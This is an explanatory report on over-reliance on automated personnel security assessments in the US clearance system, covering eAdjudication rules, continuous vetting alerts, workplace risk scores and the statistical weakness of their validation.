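# Over-reliance on automated personnel assessments, and manual review scaled to risk

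## What personnel assessments decide and which parts are automated

Personnel vetting is the checks an organisation makes to decide whether to trust a person with a job or with access to something sensitive, and later whether to keep trusting them. Governments vet people who will handle secrets, and banks and operators of critical systems vet their staff. They all worry about insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who could use it to do harm, deliberately or not.

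Investigators and security officials once did this work by hand, but software now does part of it. Its output may be an approval, a flag, a score or a written summary, and any such output used in a trust decision is an automated assessment. These assessments are sometimes wrong, and the people who receive them, or the organisations that build procedures around them, may rely on them more than their accuracy justifies. Most of the public evidence comes from the US security clearance system, which is very large and whose overseers publish figures.

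### One applicant's path

Suppose a defence contractor offers an engineer a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. According to the US government's fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*, the agency first grades how much damage a person in that position could do, and the grade determines the depth of the investigation. Top Secret positions fall in the highest tier.

The offer is conditional. The engineer gives fingerprints and completes an electronic questionnaire about where she has lived, her past jobs, her foreign travel and her close associates. In this example, she reports a brother who lives abroad and a debt that went to collections two years ago.

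The next step is an initial screening, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND. The agency may then make a preliminary determination, which lets a person start work before the full investigation ends. It bases this decision on partial data, namely clean forms, fingerprints and a few record checks that tend to reveal problems. The engineer may have to wait until the investigation ends because she has a debt on her form. About 80 percent of workers can start early, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs US vetting reform. That figure is uncertain because only about half of agencies had supplied data.

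Investigators then compare her answers with records, follow up gaps, and interview her and people who know her well. They usually act for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is part of the Pentagon. DCSA conducts 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The investigators collect information but do not decide who gets access, and Walsh and colleagues assure applicants that nobody passes or fails the interview. The finished report goes to an adjudicator, a trained official from outside the investigation, who grants or refuses access in a decision called the adjudication. For certain jobs, some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add a polygraph test or a medical or psychological evaluation.

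If the adjudicator approves, the engineer enters continuous vetting, an ongoing automated check of records about people who already have access. Under the older system, she would have faced a new investigation every few years. Now, if police arrest her in her third year on the job, a record check should find the arrest and trigger an alert, and a security official should look into it.

### What the adjudicator weighs

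The Security Executive Agent (2017), a role the Director of National Intelligence fills, set the standard for these decisions in a directive usually called SEAD-4. Its 13 guidelines each cover one area of possible concern, such as foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct or the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that ease it.

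Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs all the reliable information about someone, favourable and unfavourable, rather than adding up points. The adjudicator considers how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether someone could use it to put pressure on them, and whether it is likely to happen again. The directive calls for an "overall common sense judgment", but the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. One serious concern or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal.

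The engineer's debt shows why such a standard is hard to automate. Walsh and colleagues explain that adjudicators worry less about debt from a medical emergency that the person is working to pay off than about debt from gambling. Yet a credit record may look the same in both cases. How much her brother matters depends on the country, his position there and how close they are; no country disqualifies an applicant automatically. Besides approving or denying a case, an adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning about future conduct, or approval with an exception where the agency can manage a specific risk.

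### Three kinds of automation

Software enters this process in three forms, and agencies give each a different amount of authority.

The US system eAdjudication uses fixed rules to approve cases that contain no adverse information. It sends every other case to a human and cannot refuse anyone. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar service, eVetting, which automates the adjudication of less complex cases so that agencies don't have to review them manually. In *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System*, Overbaugh (2026), testifying to Congress as acting director of DCSA, said that business rules would decide some public trust cases (jobs where misconduct could damage confidence in government). Similar rules would grant interim Secret clearances while the full investigation is under way.

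Automatic approval is somewhat in tension with SEAD-4, under which "appropriately trained adjudicative personnel" weigh the information and make the decision. The two are compatible if a file with no unfavourable information leaves nothing to weigh. But a clean file is reassuring only if the checks behind it would have found any unfavourable information that existed.

**Formally, record monitoring and risk scores only inform decisions that people make.** Security personnel decide how to respond to each continuous vetting alert, but an alert can have consequences before anyone has resolved it. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported a complaint from LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions or programmes. Agencies still receive self-reports and updated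 questionnaires, but an employee whose records stay clean now keeps access without a new full investigation, so the absence of alerts has replaced much of the function of a renewed approval.

**Language models can give advice in a more persuasive form.** They can read a long file, pick out the passages relevant to a guideline, write a summary and suggest a conclusion. US officials describe AI in clearance work as an aid to a human decision. Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, said in June 2026 that the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring a human a package of evidence, as Defense One reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). The package should let a senior analyst say that "this is exactly the conclusion I will come to". Nehmer did not name the systems, so it is unclear whether they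 are language models. Software in this role cannot approve or refuse a clearance, but an adjudicator who reads a summary instead of the file sees only what the software selected, and may never come across a reason to disagree.

### How far automation has gone, and why

DCSA completed about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal year 2025 and had roughly 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting*. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), 78 percent of the population that the Performance Accountability Council tracks was enrolled. Among people in public trust jobs with no national security role, 54 percent were enrolled, double the share nine months earlier. Thirty-nine agencies used eVetting, up from 34 the year before, but the target was 68.

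The largest change came at the end of June 2026, when DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. DCSA (2026) had announced the policy for cleared contractors in May. Use had already fallen sharply, from 7,716 reinvestigations scheduled in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 73 in the quarter when DCSA stopped offering them.

Backlogs are the most obvious reason to automate. The number of cases waiting for investigation peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, by Overbaugh's account, and fell to about 100,000 in January 2026. It has since risen to 121,000 in the Performance Accountability Council's main progress report and to more than 152,000 in its supplement. Some of the new work comes from automation itself. Continuous vetting alerts that an investigator had to resolve rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the council.

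The volume of alerts explains the strain. Czyz cited a rise from about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. The Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter, apparently using a broader definition of an alert, and Jamison reported that 92 percent of them were low-risk. Their average review time was 13 days. Software that saves adjudicators time at one stage can therefore create work for other people at another stage.

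Backlogs lead to long waits. The fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases took an average of 148 days from start to finish in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, down from 206 a year earlier but still about twice the 75-day target. These figures may be unreliable, since GAO found in December 2025 that more than 60 percent of the fiscal 2024 timing data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete.

Automated approval saves labour. The Performance Accountability Council credits eVetting with getting people to work weeks sooner, and according to Czyz, the council hopes more broadly that automating low-risk cases will free adjudicators for complex ones. Automation can also make decisions more consistent, because a fixed rule gives two identical files the same result, while two adjudicators might not. People with similar backgrounds can still get different answers from different agencies, because agencies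 add their own requirements to the common standards.

Much of the planned automation depends on an IT system that is years late. The Pentagon began developing the National Background Investigation Services, or NBIS, in 2016, after two breaches the year before had compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. It expected to finish in 2019, but missed that date and later ones. In early 2024, DCSA paused the programme and switched from building entirely new infrastructure to modernising the old systems. Spending reached $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, including about $1.3 billion to keep the legacy systems running. The Pentagon projects another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031.

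The current plan is to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027 and the wider vetting reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, a year later. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, and Czyz told Congress that at least 46 percent of the NBIS-related milestones had slipped since April 2025. Overbaugh, speaking for the agency responsible, called earlier assurances to the same committee "too rosy". Meanwhile, agencies are enrolling people in older monitoring systems. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their move to continuous vetting.

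### Misses, false alarms and over-reliance

An automated assessment of a person has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the software reports a problem that should stop or delay approval and whether such a problem exists.

| | The case holds such a problem | The case holds no such problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable result** | Miss | Correct approval |
| **Flag** | Correct flag | False alarm |

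The Pentagon's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, calls a correct approval a "hit" in its older reports on automated adjudication. This can confuse readers, because in most other writing about detection a hit is a problem correctly caught.

In the engineer's case, a miss would be a favourable result when her debt came from gambling that she has not stopped. A false alarm would be a flag on a debt that she had already paid off. A result is a miss only if there was a problem to find at the time. If an applicant with no such problem is approved and starts selling secrets six years later, the original approval was not a miss, though continuous vetting might still miss the signs when they appear. A false alarm takes up the applicant's time and some hours of a reviewer's, and the applicant may lose the job. The harm from a miss depends on what the position allows its holder to do.

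Over-reliance means giving an automated assessment more weight in a decision than its accuracy warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies, which psychologists have studied in experiments for decades. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the adjudicator sees no warning about the engineer's finances and never asks where the debt came from. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on the machine's wrong advice. Software might attach a stranger's arrest record to the engineer, and the adjudicator might refuse her because of it.

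Over-reliance can occur even when there is no reviewer to be careless, because nobody reads the file when fixed rules approve a case. If the rules miss too much for the kind of job in question, the mistake lies with the people who wrote them and chose which cases to put through them, and it affects every similar case.

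## Clearing cases by fixed rules

The US government has used eAdjudication to approve cases by fixed rules since about 2009. PERSEREC started the research behind it in 2003, and a 2008 executive order authorised automated procedures for deciding who may see classified information. In its early years, the software approved about 30 percent of Secret clearances at the defence organisations that used it, according to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*.

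The system was built for less sensitive jobs. DCSA's *e-Adjudication* lists Tier 1 investigations, which cover non-sensitive jobs and passes to federal buildings and networks, and Tier 3 investigations, which cover Secret clearances. The system doesn't cover the engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance, so a human adjudicator would decide her case even if her file showed no problems.

### Five steps to an approval

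eAdjudication works from two electronic files. One is the applicant's questionnaire. The other summarises the investigation, listing each check with a short result code such as "no record" or "issues". Youpa, Baweja and colleagues (2018), in *Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation*, set out the process for a Secret clearance:

1. The software runs pre-checks. The file must be machine-readable, give a full name and Social Security number, and contain only the expected types of check. It must also carry the code "G", which the investigating agency assigns when it has found no issues.
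2. The software compares the questionnaire answers with a list of permitted answers. A "yes" to the question about illegal drugs fails, and so does a missing answer in a required field.
3. It confirms that the investigation includes every required check and that each check has a permitted result.
4. It searches internal security records for any incident reported since the investigation began.
5. If nothing has failed, it approves the case. One failure at any step sends the case to a human.

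The software can approve a case but never refuse one, so an eAdjudication outcome of "unfavorable" in PERSEREC's reports means only that a person has to look at the file. An adjudicator may decide that a repaid debt no longer matters, but the software's rules can't weigh one fact against another.

This design protects applicants from being turned down by a machine, but it protects the organisation much less. A human adjudicator can correct a false alarm, though this takes some time. Nobody reviews an approved file, so a missed problem stays undetected unless an audit happens to find it. The rules for automatic approval therefore have to be strict.

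eAdjudication relies heavily on the "G" requirement. The investigating agency grades the file before the software processes it, so the software is a second screen and cannot find a problem that the investigators overlooked.

### What the rules flag and what they let through

An interagency group chose the permitted values so that a human would review anything of possible interest. *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who misremembers the month of graduation. The case fails because the date on the form disagrees with the school's record.

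Other flags were just as harmless. Boys under 18 failed because they truthfully answered that they had not registered for the military draft, which they did not yet have to do. Some military academy cadets appear to have failed because they reported military service but had no service record yet. Software faults caused more flags. The system passed on unfinished checks as blanks instead of marking them "pending", which the rules often permit. That fault caused about half the flags on new Secret cases in the last round of the 2018 tests.

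Foreign relatives are a more serious matter. In the 2020 sample of Secret cases, the rule on relatives' citizenship flagged 1,114 files, most often because of a Mexican relative. The flag leads to a review, not a refusal, but applicants with foreign relatives are likely to wait longer than others with equally good records.

The rules allow missing information more readily than contradictions. Under the 2020 rules for Secret cases, an inquiry to a local police force could pass even if investigators couldn't reach the force or the force wanted a fee. Investigators are supposed to take further steps when a police inquiry goes unanswered, and an FBI fingerprint search provides some of the same information, so one missing reply doesn't necessarily leave a gap. Still, some files pass partly because a source never replied, and those files are weaker grounds for trust.

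### Testing the rules on past cases

PERSEREC tested the rules on completed cases and compared the results with human adjudicators' decisions. Youpa and colleagues used only files coded "G", while Baweja and colleagues used files of every code because they were looking for flags that the government could safely drop.

| Sample | Files | Software approved | Software referred, human approved | Human outcome unfavourable | Missed |
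|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youpa and colleagues, new Secret cases | 2,444 | 1,349 (55%) | 1,095 | 0 | 0 |
| Youpa and colleagues, Secret reinvestigations | 1,256 | 863 (69%) | 393 | 0 | 0 |
| Youpa and colleagues, Tier 1 | 1,547 | 733 (47%) | 714 | 100 | 0 |
| Baweja and colleagues, new Secret cases, baseline rules | 6,331 | 224 (3.5%) | 6,106 | 1 | 0 |
| Baweja and colleagues, Tier 1, baseline rules | 2,694 | 428 (16%) | 2,254 | 12 | 0 |

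The approval rate for new Secret cases is 55 percent in one study and 3.5 percent in the other. Part of the gap comes from the codes, since only 2,084 of the 6,331 files in the later sample carried a "G", but even among those, only about one in nine passed. Baweja and colleagues attributed many of the failures to extra checks that had no written rule, such as an immigration check on a foreign-born spouse. Both studies used convenience samples (files that happened to be available), so neither rate applies to applicants in general.

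After testing a series of changes, Baweja and colleagues settled on rules that approved 787 of the Secret cases (12.4 percent) and 945 of the Tier 1 cases (35.1 percent), again with no misses.

### What "no misses" proves

This proves very little about Secret clearances, because the 2020 sample contained only one case that a human had not approved. Software that approved all 6,331 files without reviewing them would have disagreed with the adjudicators only once. In that one case, the government had sent the applicant a statement of its reasons for concern and was waiting for a reply, so even this was not a final refusal.

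A short calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Let *m* be the true miss rate, meaning the share of cases with an unfavourable human outcome that the rules would approve. If a sample contains *n* such cases, drawn independently and at random, the chance that the rules catch all of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

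With one case, the bound is 1 − 0.05, or 95 percent. Rules that wrongly approved 95 percent of unacceptable applicants would still have had a one in 20 chance of a perfect score on this sample. With the 12 Tier 1 cases, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 percent. Getting the bound below 1 percent would take 299 unfavourable cases with no misses.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the data, and the true rate could be far lower. Rules this strict will catch most bad cases because they flag nearly everything. Approving 3.5 percent of files at random would also have had a 96.5 percent chance of flagging the one unfavourable Secret case, so that result is weak evidence that the rules can tell files apart. The Tier 1 results are somewhat better evidence. Random approval at the baseline rate of 16 percent would have flagged all 12 cases about one time in eight, and at the final rate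 of 35 percent, less than one time in a hundred.

The 12 cases are a poor stand-in for refusals, though. Seven of those applicants were approved with counselling or a warning, four were approved after further review by the organisation that had requested the investigation, and only one was denied. If only denials count, *n* is 1 again and the bound goes back to 95 percent. Baweja and colleagues also removed 246 Tier 1 cases that adjudicators had returned to the requesting organisation. An adjudicator might return a case for lack of information or because the file contained something adverse, so the removed cases may have included some of the most useful test cases.

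The 2018 study found no misses among 100 unfavourable Tier 1 cases, which gives the best bound on the miss rate in either report, about 3 percent. These seem to be cases that adjudicators handed back, since the Pentagon's adjudication facility could approve Tier 1 cases but not refuse them. The count of zero also depends on a correction. The software had approved a number of files that adjudicators handed back, which made them apparent misses. Staff at the facility re-read these files and concluded that the adjudicators had mistaken the positions for childcare jobs, which have to go back to the requesting organisation.

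The staff may well have been right. But Youpa and colleagues don't describe a similar re-reading of the Tier 1 files that both the software and the adjudicators had approved, and re-reading only the apparent misses can lower the number of misses but not raise it.

The childcare mix-up also shows that adjudicators make mistakes, so their decisions are an imperfect standard for judging the software. Some errors cannot show up when the two are compared. If an applicant owes money to an illegal bookmaker and no record shows it, the adjudicator and the software both approve the clean file, and the approval counts as correct even though the case held a disqualifying problem. Neither study followed approved people to see what they did afterwards.

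The studies do support the narrower claim that when the software approves a "G" file, an adjudicator would almost always have approved it too. All 1,349 approvals of new Secret cases in the 2018 study matched the human decision. By the same formula, an adjudicator would have refused no more than about 0.2 percent of such approvals. This evidence is useful to an agency that wants to stop paying people to read clean files, but much less useful for judging how the rules would treat the rare applicant who ought to be refused.

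Youpa and colleagues recognized this gap and recommended testing the rules on cases that had ended in denial or revocation, regardless of their code. Two years later, the Secret sample still contained no final refusals. Even a large collection of refusals would need some care, because most would presumably carry a code for serious issues and fail at the first step. The informative refusals are those in files that the investigating agency had graded as clean.

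### The pressure to loosen the rules

In the 2020 Secret sample, the baseline rules sent 6,107 files to human adjudicators, who approved all but one. According to the Pentagon's adjudication facility, the first version of eAdjudication saved nearly $3.2 million in salaries, equal to more than 28 full-time staff. Each unnecessary referral slightly reduces that saving and keeps an applicant waiting.

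The first version accepted files coded "R", for "no actionable issues", as well as "G". When new rules were introduced in 2016, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, insisted that only "G" files be accepted, because Secret-level investigations would now also be used to decide whether new civil servants were suitable for their jobs. PERSEREC (2019) then proposed accepting "R" again, adding "A" (minor issues) and dropping the rule on draft registration. Together, these changes reduced false alarms by 8.4 percent in its tests.

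The 2020 study then tested code "E", which Baweja and colleagues gloss as "other disqualifying issues". It was the most common code in the Secret sample, with 2,835 files, and despite the label, adjudicators had approved at least 2,834 of them. The researchers said they admitted "E" because "E" and "G" files tended to set off similar flags. Admitting it raised automatic approvals from 591 to 787, so other rules still stopped more than 90 percent of the "E" files.

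The label therefore sounds more alarming than the change is. Some of the other changes deserve more scrutiny. Among Secret cases, accepting employment inquiries that had come back as undeliverable contributed most to the earlier gains. For Tier 1, the last round of changes raised approvals from 562 to 945. Much of that round consisted of accepting checks that had produced no answer, including police checks where the force wanted a fee or a signed release. Such changes save work, but they also lead the software to approve people about whom the government knows less.

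None of these changes produced a miss, but the Secret sample contained only one unfavourable case, so a change could fail the test there only by clearing that file. Baweja and colleagues acknowledge that their tests "cannot guarantee" that there would be no misses in a population with more denials, and they advise officials to consider the risk of each change in itself. The decision therefore depends largely on judging what a value means. This is easy when a 17-year-old has not registered for the draft, but harder when a police force never answered.

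Baweja and colleagues thought few useful adjustments of this kind remained. Apart from the case code and the unexpected checks, the biggest source of flags was the credit check, which stopped 1,390 Secret files. The existing rules used only the check's result code, so telling a small old debt from a large new one would require software that processes more of the file. The researchers suggested language processing for similar problems, such as judging whether a discrepancy in someone's job history was trivial.

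### The rules in 2026

eAdjudication now goes by the name eVetting, and its scope has grown. PERSEREC described a tool for clean cases. The Performance Accountability Council, in its report for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, describes one for cases with "no or low-risk issues". It doesn't list the codes or values that now pass, so the practical difference is hard to judge.

New rules for Tier 2, which covers moderate-risk public trust jobs, came out in 2025, and DCSA put them into the system in early 2026. The council says people whose cases qualify can start work more than 20 days sooner. Its report gives no figures on misses under the new rules.

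Writing to agencies on behalf of OPM, Knouff (2026) reported in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* that agencies used eVetting for 102,100 favourable decisions in fiscal 2025. Overbaugh testified that DCSA carried out about 850,000 Secret-level and suitability investigations that year. The automatic approvals equalled about 12 percent of that number, although the two counts may not cover the same cases.

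Knouff's memo also shifts the burden of proof to agencies that decline the service. It says agencies should use the service wherever it is available, and should base any decision to decline on "demonstrable data" rather than internal preferences. An agency worried about misses would struggle to meet that standard because misses are rare and hard to see. PERSEREC itself could not find enough refusals to measure misses. Data on delays and reviewers' hours is much easier to collect, so a dispute settled by the available data will tend to favour automation even if the worry is sound. The Performance Accountability Council set October 2026 as the date for full adoption.

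DCSA (2026) promised in its strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision". When software approves a case under fixed rules, nobody makes a decision about the individual, so the promise can only mean that officials answer for the rules.

The council scheduled the next step, automating preliminary determinations, for August 2026. These early decisions let people start work before their investigation ends. The software would approve people based on a few early checks, so a clean result would rule out less than it does at the end of an investigation. The full investigation could still catch a mistake, but the person might already have had access for weeks or months.

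## Continuous monitoring, risk scores and rare threats

An approval rests on what investigators knew at the time, and people change afterwards. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) draws on research by PERSEREC, which Lang directed, into more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War. All but one appear to have entered government service without intending harm. Their initial vetting was probably correct, and their money troubles, grievances or divided loyalties came later.

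Some convicted spies said they saw the five years between Top Secret reinvestigations as an opportunity, because they were checked little during that time. A few stepped up their spying and planned to leave government before their next reinvestigation was due.

Organisations now watch people during that interval in two main ways. Continuous vetting searches outside records, such as records of arrests and debts, while workplace monitoring tracks what people do on their employer's computers and may turn it into a risk score.

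### From a record to an alert

Continuous vetting grew out of a PERSEREC project called the Automated Continuous Evaluation System, or ACES. *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013) traces ACES to 1990s work on making credit reports easier for adjudicators to use. In 1999, the Pentagon asked for a prototype that would pull a person's records from several databases and check whether any unfavorable information exceeded a set threshold. The prototype would also determine when the results justified an early reinvestigation, and send the results to investigators and adjudicators.

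The first version of ACES ran from 2004 to 2009 and could start about 5,000 checks a week. Some data providers ran the searches themselves and replied by post, so a batch could take several weeks. The second version drew on more than 40 government and commercial databases and could be scaled up to five million cases a year. PERSEREC, which was judging its own system, reported that in pilot projects ACES found problems at least as well as human investigators and often better.

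According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2020), today's checks cover seven categories of data: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. Jones notes in *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* that an interim standard from January 2021 required only the eligibility, terrorism and criminal checks. Agencies can also add their own checks, such as monitoring computer use.

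Suppose the engineer from the earlier example stops paying a loan after she gets her clearance. Her lender reports the missed payments to a credit bureau. The vetting software searches the bureau's data for her personal identifiers, finds a match and generates an alert if the debt is above a threshold. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, lists overdue debts above a set amount as a common trigger.

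DCSA staff then check whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, as DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes. If it is, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide what to do. They may work with the engineer on a repayment plan, or suspend or revoke her clearance. The software's alert shows only that a debt in her name passed a threshold and doesn't explain why.

An agency can learn of arrests more reliably through the FBI's Rap Back service. The FBI keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if the same prints turn up in a later arrest. The minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, describe a phased rollout to contractors, starting with people whose fingerprints the government has had since May 2018.

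Even the serious alerts take a lot of staff time. By Jamison's figures, the 2 percent of alerts that the Department of Homeland Security rated high-risk came to over 10,000 in one quarter. DCSA has also had trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts.

### What monitoring finds sooner

The best argument for continuous vetting is that it brings potentially adverse information to light sooner. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) cites Pentagon figures that this information now arrives, on average, three years sooner for Top Secret clearance holders and seven years sooner for Secret clearance holders.

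These gains are larger than a simple calculation would predict. If problems arose evenly across a five-year or ten-year cycle, the average wait for the next investigation would be two and a half or five years. Late reinvestigations could explain some of the difference, and so could a young workforce, because a soldier who gets into trouble in the second year of a Secret clearance has eight years until the next investigation. Many such soldiers would leave the service first, and the old system would never have found the problem.

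Two cases illustrate the benefit of continuous vetting. In October 2021, when the Pentagon finished enrolling its clearance holders in the programme, DCSA's director William Lietzau described an employee with a fugitive warrant for attempted murder and assault. According to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), DCSA received and validated the alert five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reported a second case, involving ties to known or suspected terrorists. That alert came eight years early, and police arrested the person. An agency promoting its own programme picks its best examples, but leaving either person in place for years would be hard to defend.

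Monitoring also finds things that people should have reported themselves. During part of fiscal 2021, DCSA received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, and according to ClearanceJobs, roughly half of those people had not already disclosed the matter, though the rules require it. Most alerts concerned crime or money. The recruitment blog post *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. With some four million people enrolled, that comes to roughly 45,000 alerts a quarter about matters the government had not known of.

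None of these figures measures how many threats go undetected. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues at RAND reviewed such programmes in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (2019) and found their effectiveness "somewhat obscure". In 2021, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the Director of National Intelligence to develop performance measures. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors were still asking DCSA in September 2026 what types of alert it receives and how long they take to resolve. The Performance Accountability Council rates progress on its risk-management goal as "Poor", because delays to planned improvements have limited the effectiveness of continuous vetting.

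Ending routine reinvestigations saves time, but agencies also lose information that investigators could have learned from colleagues and neighbours and that no database holds. Contractors now only update a questionnaire every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). According to NISPPAC, the Department of Energy now reinvestigates people only after monitoring has flagged something.

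### What a workplace risk score means

Employers can watch computer activity far more closely than private life. Monitoring software may log when people sign in, which files they open, what they print and what they copy to a portable drive. User and entity behaviour analytics software then compares each person's behaviour with their own past behaviour and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. Some tools can also use language models to score the text of messages.

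An invented example shows how such a score might work. The engineer usually opens about 100 design files a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count typically varies) of 30 files. One week she opens 220, which is (220 − 100) / 30 = 4 standard deviations above her average, so the software adds 40 points to her score. It adds 25 more because some files belonged to another project, and 10 because she worked late. Her score is now 75 out of 100, and the company's policy is to review anyone above 70.

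Her score means only that her week was unusual in ways that someone chose to count and weight, not that there is a 75 percent chance she is stealing designs. She may be preparing for an audit. Lang makes the same point about a standard warning sign, attempts to open files outside a person's own work. A thief does this, but so does a conscientious employee who wants to understand the organisation better.

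To turn the score into a probability, the company would need to know how often people with similar scores proved to be real threats. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of a threat after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a given score is among real threats than among everyone else. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is a real threat and scores above 70 are 100 times more common among threats. The odds that an employee who scores above 70 is a threat are about 100 to 9,999, or a probability of roughly 1 percent. That may justify a discreet look at what the employee was doing, but it would be a very poor reason for a suspension.

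For the most serious threats, nobody has enough cases to estimate the likelihood ratio well. Lang compares the roughly 200 convicted spies with the more than 20 million people who have held clearances since the war, a rate of about one in 100,000. He considers it statistically unworkable to build a valid and reliable predictive model of a complex event that rare. Undetected spies would raise the true rate, but nobody can train a model on them without knowing who they are.

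More common offences, such as theft of unclassified but sensitive data, provide more cases, but motives range from greed to revenge, and some people plan for months while others act on a sudden opportunity. Lang knew of no model that could predict with reasonable precision when a particular person would attempt something harmful. If employers investigate only people with high scores, they will find wrongdoing only in that group, and the tool will look better than it is.

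Lang still calls well-developed models essential. Organisations can use their scores to decide where to look first, because the models can show which conditions make trouble more likely, such as a hostile workplace, and greatly reduce the number of people to look into.

### How real problems escape monitoring

Some harmful behaviour leaves no trace in the data that monitoring software collects. Lang cites a PERSEREC study of people who removed sensitive material, in which 73 percent did so without technological means. The most common method was to hide it in a bag or in clothing. Eleven people took nothing physical and memorised what they wanted. A tool that counts downloads would be of little use against someone who reads a document as part of the job and remembers it.

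Other problems leave a record that is wrong or incomplete. In September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's computer technician with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a parked car. *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014), a report by the staff of the House oversight committee, found that the investigators who vetted him had relied on court records instead of obtaining the police report. The file that reached the Navy's adjudicators described him as deflating the tyres and did not mention a gun.

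Even a careful reader of that file could not have learned of the shooting. An automated check that relied on the same court record would have repeated the omission, perhaps with more apparent authority. But the case also supports the argument for monitoring. Police arrested Alexis again in 2008, and in 2010 after he fired a gun in his flat. Under the ten-year cycle, his next reinvestigation was still years away. A continuous check of arrests might have brought either incident to an adjudicator's attention.

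A correct record can also be attached to the wrong person. The software matches records using personal identifiers, so a mistyped date of birth or a shared name could link one employee's arrest to another employee. The second employee would then be falsely flagged, while the one who was arrested would not be flagged at all. Lang therefore advises organisations to ask, before adding any new data source, how they will confirm whose records it contains. Fingerprint matching largely solves this problem for arrests, but nothing similar exists for debts.

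Human review catches some of these errors before someone loses a clearance because of them. Over one year, the Pentagon's office of hearings and appeals reviewed 1,024 draft statements of reasons, which tell people why the government may refuse or revoke their clearance. According to NISPPAC, the office rejected 90 of them as factually or legally inaccurate. The figure doesn't separate bad data from bad legal work, but almost 9 percent is a high error rate for cases that had already been investigated and adjudicated. Nobody similarly checks the far larger number of people who never set off an alert.

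The monitoring programme's records can also be wrong. On 22 January 2026, DCSA updated the system that Pentagon security staff use to look up clearances, and the system began wrongly showing people as unenrolled from continuous vetting. DCSA's *DISS Update* (2026) reports that the agency corrected the statuses on 28 January and finished the repair the next day. DCSA did not publish the number of people affected. According to the agency, the fault was in the displayed status, so monitoring may have continued as normal.

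That error was fairly easy to notice, because a security officer who saw an employee listed as unenrolled had a reason to ask why. It would be harder to notice if the system wrongly listed someone as enrolled, because the absence of alerts would look like good behaviour. Such mistakes could happen when people change jobs, since DCSA re-enrols them automatically only once the new employer's security office has registered a relationship with them. DCSA has urged security staff to keep those entries up to date.

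In the remaining cases, colleagues noticed worrying behaviour, but the information never reached anyone who could act on it. Lang finds that in most insider incidents, especially malicious ones, somebody in the organisation knew of such behaviour but did not report it, or others mishandled the report. People stay silent because they don't want to inform on a colleague or get them fired, because they fear retaliation, or because they assume someone else has already spoken up.

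This also happened with Alexis. In August 2013, about six weeks before the attack, he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices and that people were using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The police passed their report to the nearby naval station. Managers at his company also knew he was behaving strangely. They briefly withdrew his access, then restored it and did not tell the government. A Navy investigation later concluded that the company had failed in its duty to report.

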